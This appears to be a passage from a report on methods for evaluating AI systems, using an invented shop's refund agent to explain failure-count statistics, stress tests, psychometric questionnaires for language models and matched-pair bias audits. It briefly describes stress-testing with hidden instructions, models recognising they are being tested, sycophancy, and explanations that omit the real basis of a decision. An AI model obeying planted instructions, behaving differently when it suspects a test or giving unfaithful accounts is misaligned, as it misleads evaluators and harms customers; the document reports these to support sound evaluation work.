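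Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report disengagements, occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. In their own example, Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, together with the miles driven each month. They first used a Poisson model, the standard one for counts of independent events, in which the variance of a count equals its average.

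Real failures are often more tightly bunched than that, which is called overdispersion. Suppose the refund agent makes 0, 0, 1 and 23 wrong payments in four equally busy weeks, an average of 6, because a trick spread online in the last week. To measure the bunching, the shop squares each week's difference from the average, divides by the average, adds up the results and divides by 3, one less than the number of weeks. A Poisson process would give about 1, and this record gives about 21. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate, must then be multiplied by the square root of 21, or about 4.6.

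The cars' records were less extreme. The last column below is calculated from the corrected standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion | Monthly change in rate | 95% range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
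| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Its rate also seemed to be falling. The estimated trend was −0.021 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.011, which is close to statistical significance. After the correction, the standard error was 0.016, and Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the improvement from zero. They conclude that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring and not report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from zero after the correction.

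The correction widens the uncertainty but doesn't explain the bunching, which could come from a change of routes or cars. The analysis also combines all of a company's cars, although some may be worse than others. Disengagements are also an imperfect guide to crashes, since drivers can take over when there is no danger, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. The refund agent's records would have a similar gap if the shop counted only the wrong payments that customers complained about, since a customer who receives somebody else's refund may well not complain.

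The shop can still copy the method by logging every wrong payment, along with that week's request count and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. It would then check whether the wrong payments were bunched together in time before saying that an update had helped.

### Stress tests and extrapolation

Engineers who cannot wait for rare failures try to provoke them. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up a test of an AI system: run more tasks in the same time, feed it difficult or corrupted inputs, or make its surroundings worse, for instance by breaking its tools. A test of the refund agent could include forged receipts, hidden instructions and an order database that keeps timing out.

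A stress test is good at finding faults, but it does not measure how often they will occur in ordinary use. An engineer who overloads a steel cable can estimate its life under normal loads because engineers understand how metal responds to load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no comparable scale of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events, and a slightly different combination may be harmless. They regard stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging.

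Evaluators can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use if they know how often the stressful condition occurs. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, and the agent resists all 3,000 hidden instructions in a test. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it obeys at most 1 in 1,000 of them, so hidden instructions cause at most one wrong payment per million requests. A general test would need about 3 million requests without a failure to support the same limit.

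The shortcut covers only that one hazard, though, and the test instructions must resemble those that real fraudsters write. The frequency of attacks can also change quickly. If fraudsters learn that the shop uses an AI agent and start hiding instructions in 1 request in 10, the limit becomes 1 in 10,000. The shop should therefore track how often it sees such attacks, including the ones that fail.

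Another approach, reliability growth modeling, uses the times between past failures to predict how dependable a program will become as developers fix its faults. The improvement usually slows, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

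Butler and Finelli tried extending such a trend to the level that aircraft need. In an earlier experiment, programmers had removed six bugs from a program, and its chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08%. The target was more than a hundred billion times lower still. A line through the six points reached it after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The same calculation for five other programs gave from 9 to 58 bugs.

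Shorter extrapolations are easier to defend because people can check them. Littlewood and Strigini recommend applying several growth models to the same failure record and seeing which predict the later failures well. The shop could use the wrong payments from its first six months to forecast those in the seventh, and trust a growth model only after it had made several accurate forecasts. It would have to start again if the developer replaced the underlying language model.

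## Giving questionnaires to a model

Counting rare failures takes thousands of tests. Asking a model about itself takes much less work, and researchers often do this with the questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters give people, on subjects such as personality, moral values, politics and attitudes to risk. Some want to know whether a model tends towards risky or harmful choices. Others use models as cheap substitutes for human survey respondents.

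The invented shop might use a questionnaire to choose between two models for its refund agent. It could have each model rate a few dozen statements like "I check the evidence before I agree to a request" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then rent the model whose ratings suggest it is more careful.

That makes sense only if the model's answers depend on what the statements say, and if they accurately describe a lasting tendency that carries over to refunds. These assumptions are shaky even for people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific human behaviours at more than about 0.20. But people mostly respond to the content of a question, which models often fail to do.

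### Separating a trait from a response bias

Neuroticism is the tendency to worry and get upset. A questionnaire can measure it with forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things"), and reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of it ("I keep my cool"). An anxious person agrees with the first kind and disagrees with the second, while a respondent with a response bias towards the high end of the scale agrees with both.

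Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into a simple model of how a respondent answers:

answer = midpoint ± (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The sign is plus for a forward-keyed item and minus for a reverse-keyed one. The bias has the same sign in both, so an evaluator can separate it from the trait by comparing the average answers to the two kinds of item:

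trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model answers a neuroticism questionnaire on a 1-to-5 agreement scale with a midpoint of 3. It averages 4.2 on forward items, where agreement indicates high neuroticism, and 3.8 on reverse items, where agreement indicates low neuroticism. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) ÷ 2 = 3.2, close to neutral, and the bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 3.8) ÷ 2 − 3 = 1.0.

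An evaluator who used only the forward items would report a score of 4.2 and conclude that the model is very anxious. With only the reverse items, the evaluator would flip the scale before scoring, as psychologists do, and report 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which suggests a calm model. An equally anxious model with no bias would score 3.2 on either set.

### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-source and 10 proprietary models on 29 instruments. Five came from a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 people for the risk instruments. They normally gave the models each item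 in a fresh conversation.

If traits drive the answers, respondents who agree more with the forward items on average should agree less with the reverse items. People showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.82 between the two averages for neuroticism. The correlation for models was +0.68, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Under the response model, ignoring noise, bias accounts for (1 + correlation) ÷ 2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, these estimates ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

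These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not mean that bias makes up 81–90% of any one model's answer. If developers had trained every model to have nearly the same personality, bias would explain most of the remaining differences even if it were small. The models' trait estimates did cluster near the midpoint of the scale. Whether the bias is large or small, an evaluator who ranks models by their raw scores on a one-sided questionnaire is mostly ranking their biases.

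Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive when the researchers excluded them. The correlations also stayed positive without the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, which models sometimes misread. The cause of the bias is unknown, but a general habit of agreeing with users does not explain it, because some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

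More capable models are less biased, but the improvement is uneven. Among the open-source models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the decrease was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Bias was also larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory, and risk is closer to what safety evaluators care about.

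Response bias can also make a bad questionnaire look good. Researchers often judge a questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to different items correlate, and they generally accept values above 0.70. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, but on balanced questionnaires the items barely correlated and alpha was negative. Across the 29 questionnaires, the share of reverse-keyed items had a correlation of −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 for people.

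The lottery tasks had the same flaw. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B regardless of what it says will appear risk-seeking.

Opinion surveys have a similar problem. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on 43 models in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. The models favoured the answer labelled "A" even when the researchers shuffled the options. After the researchers corrected for order and label effects, the models' answers moved towards random choice.

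### Why some studies find the questionnaires valid

The best-known positive result used the same 300-item inventory. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid personality scores, especially the larger ones and those trained to follow instructions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2025 (St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*).

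Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model 1,250 variations of the prompt, which took the place of human respondents. The variations combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats, and the model had to answer in a way that matched the biography. One biography mentioned a job in an animal shelter and a love of mushroom ravioli. For each model, the researchers then checked whether the scores across the variations agreed with those from a second personality inventory and 11 related tests.

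That design tests whether a model can play a character consistently across questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues left the models in their default state and asked whether scores reflect real differences between them. Both results can be correct, but Meyer and colleagues' result is more relevant to a shop choosing a model.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also report good validity for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama models. Their survey had 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, such as "It is easy to understand product recommendations." All 13 were forward-keyed, so a tendency to pick high numbers would make the answers agree with one another. To get varied answers, the researchers started each of 500 runs per model with a random answer to a random question and kept earlier answers in the prompt. A model given a 7 at the start may simply have continued with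 high numbers.

The study tested predictive validity by checking whether some survey answers predicted others, and it involved no actual purchases. It also counted the models as matching people because usefulness and ease of use predicted the intention to buy in both. But ease of use was the stronger predictor for people (0.65, against 0.22 for usefulness), while usefulness was stronger for all four models.

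### Comparing a model's score with a person's

A claim such as "this model is more anxious than the average person" needs measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire items measure the same thing in the same way in models and in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test for it. Researchers estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait (its loading) and the typical answer at a given level of the trait (its intercept), once for people and once for models. If the loadings or intercepts differ significantly between the two groups, researchers can reject strong invariance, and the groups' scores are not comparable.

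A questionnaire item that measures a trait in people may not measure it in a model. Agreeing with "I like to go to parties" indicates extraversion in people, but a model cannot go to parties and may rate the item low only for that reason.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) looked for such differences in 37 models that acted as respondents to workplace surveys. The models' answers kept the structure of a questionnaire on job performance. But across the surveys, their answers failed to separate an average of 67% of the pairs of subscales (groups of items about one aspect of a subject), compared with 33% for people's answers. A manager who surveyed simulated employees could therefore wrongly conclude that two different problems at work were the same.

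Models' scores on different questionnaires also overlap. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to well-being. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in scores between models. Models at one end were more willing to claim inner experiences, such as bodily sensations and grief, and less inclined to give socially desirable answers. This description of the dimension is only partial, because the six item properties that human raters scored explained 22.1% of the differences in how closely items tracked it.

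Balanced items do not remove social desirability bias. A model that answers so as to look calm, or that its developer trained to sound calm, will reject "I worry about things" and endorse "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. The formulas above include these answers in the trait score. An evaluator can tell whether the model is actually calm only by looking at its behaviour.

### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

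*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' personality scores with their behaviour in tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people predict, when chance would give 50%. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links ran in the expected direction.

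Broad traits may be the wrong thing to ask about, since they predict specific behaviour poorly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared Big Five items with questions about the exact behaviour in the test, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a card game. They ran 11 models under dozens of combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether each model's behaviour varied along with its self-reports. The specific questions worked much better, at least when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task:

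| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five items predicted almost nothing in either arrangement. The last column is more useful because customers don't give an agent a questionnaire before asking for a refund. For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared once the model could no longer see its earlier answers, so the questions had probably influenced the behaviour. For implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall across separate conversations.

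Another possibility is that human questionnaires cover the wrong things, and that models would describe themselves accurately if the items were about what models do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. About half of the rating-scale items were reverse-keyed. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors with alphas of at least 0.93.

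Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's self-report and its human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and automated graders agreed fairly well with each other (0.51), so unreliable ratings do not explain the weak correlation. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the quality that people rated most consistently. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but even there the self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

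An evaluator who relied on automated graders could have missed part of this. Self-reports of responsiveness, a broad factor for adapting to and engaging with the user, correlated 0.53 with automated grades but only 0.18 with human grades. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive, because it rests on 25 models and one test with no correction for multiple comparisons.

The gap between self-reports and behavior also appears when the questionnaire items closely match the tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into realistic situations and found that 25 models' ratings of the statements poorly predicted their choices in the situations. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) offers a possible reason. It adjusted models' internal activity directly and found that the adjustments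 that changed self-reports were almost unrelated to those that changed risk-taking, so the two may depend on largely separate processes.

These studies give an evaluator little reason to treat a model's self-report as a forecast of its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues' result for honesty suggests that some narrow questions may be predictive, but an evaluator would have to show this for each behaviour. The risk of being misled is greatest for prejudice. Jung and colleagues found that models' sexism and racism scores did not match their behaviour. They suggest that blunt statements about women or race trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

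### Who is answering

When a language model answers a questionnaire, the respondent could be the bare model, the model with a particular system prompt, or a character that the prompt describes, whereas a person who fills in a questionnaire twice is the same person both times. Jung and colleagues treat a model as an individual but note that researchers have not settled whether it is better understood as a population.

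The persona a prompt gives a model changes its answers. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models disagreed less on some items, including ones about imagery, inner speech and empathy, when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human. Han and colleagues found that telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on its sycophancy. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, assigning characters made models' self-reports steadier across conversations but did not make any model's self-reports predict its behaviour.

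Serapio-García and colleagues found that the personalities they prompted carried over to the social media posts that models wrote. A prompt may change a model's tone more easily than its decisions, which would explain both findings. The shop should therefore not assume that an agent with "careful" in its system prompt will pay out less to fraudsters.

A separate use of questionnaires is to simulate human respondents. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) gave simulated respondents trait values drawn from human data, and their answers recovered much of the structure of human personality, though less on items new to the model. If this works, it would help a pollster who wants artificial respondents, but the shop would not learn how its own agent behaves.

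Researchers also have to decide how many respondents they have. Contreras collected 258,097 answers but gave each model the same total weight, because 30 runs of one model are not 30 individuals. Li and colleagues analysed 500 runs of each model as if they were separate respondents, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

Models from the same developer are not fully independent either, because they are built with similar data and training. Contreras checked for this by leaving out one developer at a time. Most results held, but the verbosity factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. Didenko and colleagues add that the usual corrections for related data need about 50 groups to work well. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 8–12% of the time.

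Meyer and colleagues count different sizes of one model family as separate respondents, so their 56 models contain less information than 56 unrelated ones would. The main result holds despite this. The smallest of their five correlations, for agreeableness, is 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.75. If the 56 models were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.83, still far from the −0.69 found in people.

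### A procedure for the invented shop

The shop wants to know which of two models would be more careful with refunds. If it uses a questionnaire at all, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Write balanced, specific items.** Half should be forward-keyed, such as "I ask for a photo before I refund a damaged item", and half reverse-keyed, such as "I refund a damaged item on the customer's word." The shop should calculate trait and bias separately for each model, and distrust any ranking that changes when it uses only one half of the items.

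2. **Shuffle the options.** Each item should appear once with 5 as "strongly agree" and once with 5 as "strongly disagree", and the shop should average the answers after converting them to the same direction. This cancels a preference for a number or position, while the reverse-keyed items cancel a preference for agreeing. Meyer and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that flips the scale on half the items, but they have not tested it, and they found that flipping the scale on every item did not solve the problem. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not work either, according to Didenko and colleagues.

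3. **Paraphrase the items.** Several wordings of each item, checked by a person, show whether the score depends on a particular phrase. If money is short, the options matter more. Jung and colleagues found that most models handled rewording about as consistently as people did, but one kept only 19% of its answers on a sexism questionnaire when the order of the options changed. Running the same prompt again adds even less. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of dependability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

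4. **Test the full agent.** The questionnaire should go to each model with the shop's system prompt in place, with every item in a new conversation. The shop should compare the two models only on identical items. Didenko and colleagues found that the framing of a question could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, although the models stayed in much the same order.

5. **Check behaviour separately.** In new conversations, each agent should handle the same complaints with weak or missing evidence, using the real policy and a copy of the order database. People should then grade whether it asked for proof and whether it paid. If the agent with the more careful profile pays out more unsupported claims, the shop should go by the payments.

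## Matched-pair tests for unequal treatment

One hazard on the invented shop's list is that the refund agent might treat customers with equivalent claims differently because of who they are. An auditor cannot tell from the refund log whether it does. If customers with Polish names receive fewer refunds, the agent may be prejudiced, or those customers may have bought more items that the policy excludes. A matched-pair test avoids this problem by submitting cases that are identical except for one attribute and comparing how the agent treats them.

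### The résumé experiment

Social scientists have run audit studies since the 1950s to look for discrimination by race, sex, age and religion, according to Mökander. Some sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. But two people are never quite alike, and actors who know a study's purpose may behave in ways that produce the result they expect. Written applications avoid both problems.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and similar jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, adapted from those of real job seekers. They randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé of each kind and distinctively White names to the others. They took the names from birth records, asked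 people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice that people did not clearly associate with one race.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks expected from eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase that could be due to chance.

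The four résumés had to differ, because an employer who received the same one under two names would have noticed. Random assignment evened out the differences over thousands of applications. A language model that starts each conversation afresh cannot compare the two versions, so testers can submit the same text under both names.

### Running the test on a model

The shop could proceed as follows:

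1. **Fix the case.** Each complaint keeps the same wording, order record and evidence in both versions. Borderline complaints are the most useful, because an agent that approves everything has no chance to show a preference. They will also exaggerate the gap in ordinary use, where most decisions are easier.
2. **Choose the signal.** The shop might put an English name on one version and a Polish name on the other. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend several names per group, since with only one, nobody can tell a reaction to the group from a reaction to that name.
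3. **Randomize.** The shop assigns names to complaints at random and submits each version in a new conversation, in random order.
4. **Repeat.** It also submits some complaints twice with nothing changed, to see how often the agent's decision varies anyway.
5. **Compare within pairs.** Each complaint is compared only with its own twin.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe such a mistake in their own data. In part of their study, a change of wording seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups of names had appeared on different applications. On the applications that both groups shared, the effect was 0.01 points.

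### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the shop submits 1,000 complaints in both versions, with these invented results:

| | Polish name: refund | Polish name: no refund |
|---|---|---|
| **English name: refund** | 700 | 40 |
| **English name: no refund** | 20 | 240 |

The agent made the same decision both times in 940 pairs, which therefore reveal nothing about which name it favours. The other 60 are discordant pairs. If the name had no effect, about 30 should favour each side. Instead, 40 favour the English name and 20 the Polish one. McNemar's test measures how surprising that is, where b and c are the two discordant counts:

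(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (20 − 1)² ÷ 60, or about 6.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time. The gap in refund rates is (40 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

Pairing makes a large difference here because it removes the variation between complaints, which accounts for most of the total. If the shop had treated the 740 and 720 refunds as coming from 2,000 unrelated complaints, it would have calculated that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time.

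The versions differed only in a randomly assigned name, so the shop can conclude that the name caused the gap, at least for this agent, this policy and these complaints. It cannot conclude that the name changed 60 decisions, because some would have changed even if the name had stayed the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which an AI agent doing clinical work changed its action in 8.7% of identical repeats, and in 17.9% of those that concerned caution with controlled drugs. Random changes like these should occur equally in both directions, so they make a real gap harder to detect but do not create one.

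The unchanged repeats can also reveal effects that cancel out. An agent might favour English names in complaints about furniture and Polish names in complaints about clothing. If 60 discordant pairs favoured each set of names, the gap would be zero. But if the decision changed in 12% of name swaps and only 4% of identical repeats, the names must have affected some decisions.

### What studies of hiring have found

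Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models applicant profiles for 6,006 real American job postings, with four pairs of profiles per posting. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name. For each one, the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. These are four of the results, each from 24,024 pairs:

| Model | Yes to the White name only | Yes to the Black name only | Gap in points (positive favours White names) |
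|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations. Their data include only one model from before 2024, so they are stronger evidence that models differ than that the whole field changed direction.

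Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The estimated gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the 95% range excluded gaps larger than about half a point in either direction. They also added artificial disparities to some of the data to test whether their analysis could detect them. The analysis measured a large one accurately but could not distinguish the two smallest from zero.

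Both studies used short, plain prompts, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that adding realistic details can change the results. With simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, the models had almost no racial or gender gap. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instruction but added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One Mistral model's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Across the models and settings, gaps reached up to 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. These models are older than the ones Vohra and Ravikiran tested, but the results show that finding no gap with a bare prompt does not guarantee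 that a finished product will have none.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that newer models favour women. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' test.

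Much of the conflict between findings on GPT-4o-mini comes from what the researchers varied. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. For example, one applicant was a "technical lead" in the male version and a "people manager" in the female version. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers swapped the wording and the names separately. When only the names were swapped, GPT-4o-mini in the ordinary recruiter role estimated $329 less for the man, a difference that could be due to chance. The stereotypically male wording raised its estimate for both men and women.

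Wording does not explain every difference, since a DeepSeek model in the same role estimated pay $1,208 higher for men even when the wording was identical. Gao and colleagues, however, found that DeepSeek-V3.1 invited women to interviews more often. The studies may have used different versions, or a model may favour women for interviews and men on pay. Likewise, an agent that refunds both groups equally often might still offer one group less money or ask it for more proof, so the shop should record these details as well as the refund decision.

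### When another thousand pairs cost almost nothing

Bertrand and Mullainathan could send only as many résumés as there were suitable job advertisements. Tests of a model have no such limit, and with enough pairs almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If 6% of pairs are discordant, as in the shop's test, the smallest significant gap is about 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs, 0.15 points with 100,000 and 0.05 points with a million. Gemini-2.5-flash's gap of 0.37 points was significant on its own (p = 0.041), but not after correcting for testing 14 models.

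The shop should decide before the test how large a gap would matter, then check afterwards whether the whole 95% range lies below that limit. The limit depends partly on volume, since a gap of 0.37 percentage points means 370 extra refusals for every 100,000 customers in the disfavoured group.

A small test can miss a large difference in treatment. Young and Matthews varied patients' race and sex in descriptions of people in pain, using 24 configurations of 17 models in their larger study. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For ratings of pain, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For decisions about opioids, their smaller study of four models could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points. Reporting both results only as "no significant difference" would hide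 how much weaker the evidence on opioids is.

### What else a name signals

A name can suggest class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by looking up the average education of mothers who had given their babies each first name, and found little relationship between education and callbacks. Tests of AI have the same problem. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied Vohra and Ravikiran's applications, describes its names as a deliberately coarse stand-in for perceived race and gender, because the names also carry information about social class.

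Names also suggest age, since they go in and out of fashion. If the shop compared Doris with Zofia, it might be measuring a reaction to older customers. It could choose English and Polish names that were popular in the same decade and among similar families, then test age separately by stating the customer's age.

A model may also fail to infer a user's group from the signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to signal race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement. Its 14.8 million prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice. GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black in 99% of cases when the prompt said so, but in only 9% to 36% when the prompt gave a distinctively Black name, depending on the list of names. A small gap in a name test could therefore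 mean either that the model treats groups equally or that it rarely inferred race from the names.

The choice of signal for race or gender could reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues compared tests that used a single signal with the direction found by most signals. The single-signal tests gave the opposite direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Tests using names rarely differed from the majority result, while tests using dialect often did. But dialect also changes the wording of the request, so the grammar alone may change a model's response, without any inference about race. An evaluator can use several signals and report the results for each one separately.

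### Tests that look like tests

A model that sees the same résumé four times under four names has an obvious clue that it is being tested, while an employer who sees one résumé has little reason to suspect an experiment. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked all such candidates equal, and when asked later what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Whichever explanation is right, this format cannot reveal a preference.

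When the researchers mixed candidates of different quality, the models gave that explanation unprompted only 2% of the time. But the candidate listed first in these mixed lists gained 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to the effect of any group of names, so evaluators who use rankings need to rotate the order. The shop can avoid both problems by submitting one complaint at a time, although the agent might still recognise an artificial complaint.

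### Bias that the test holds fixed

A matched-pair test cannot detect unfairness that affects both versions equally. Suppose the refund agent demands a photo of every damaged item. Customers without a smartphone will lose valid claims, but the agent will refuse the English and Polish versions of those claims alike, so the measured gap will be zero.

Other features can carry information about a person even without a name. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly White ones. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed these preferences. In another of their tests, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

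Some unequal treatment is unrelated to the groups that auditors usually test. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models prefer résumés they wrote to human ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. A matched-pair test can detect this if it varies who wrote the résumé, but not if it varies only the applicant's name. The shop could likewise compare fluent complaints with clumsy ones that contain the same facts.

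### The person who acts on the output

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured what employers did, whereas a test of a model measures only its recommendation, which a recruiter may or may not follow. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose equally among racial groups when they worked alone, but picked the candidates favoured by a biased AI up to 90% of the time. The experiment had 528 participants and used simulated AI recommendations, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

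Recruiters do not always defer to AI, however. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which they trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. People who review a model's output may therefore reduce a gap in it before it affects anyone, or they may leave it unchanged. The refund agent pays without asking staff, so any gap in its decisions affects customers directly. If the shop later has staff approve each refund, it will need to test the agent and the staff together.

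## Randomized trials with people

If staff at the invented shop start approving refunds, the refund agent's error rate will no longer show how many customers get a wrong decision. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites research covering many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone. But the pair often did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

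An evaluator should test the person and the AI together whenever a person chooses what the AI sees or decides what to do with its output. The usual method is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to an AI group or a control group and compare the results. If people chose their own group instead, the most skilled or enthusiastic might pick the AI, and the researchers would credit the AI with their ability.

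### Designing the trial

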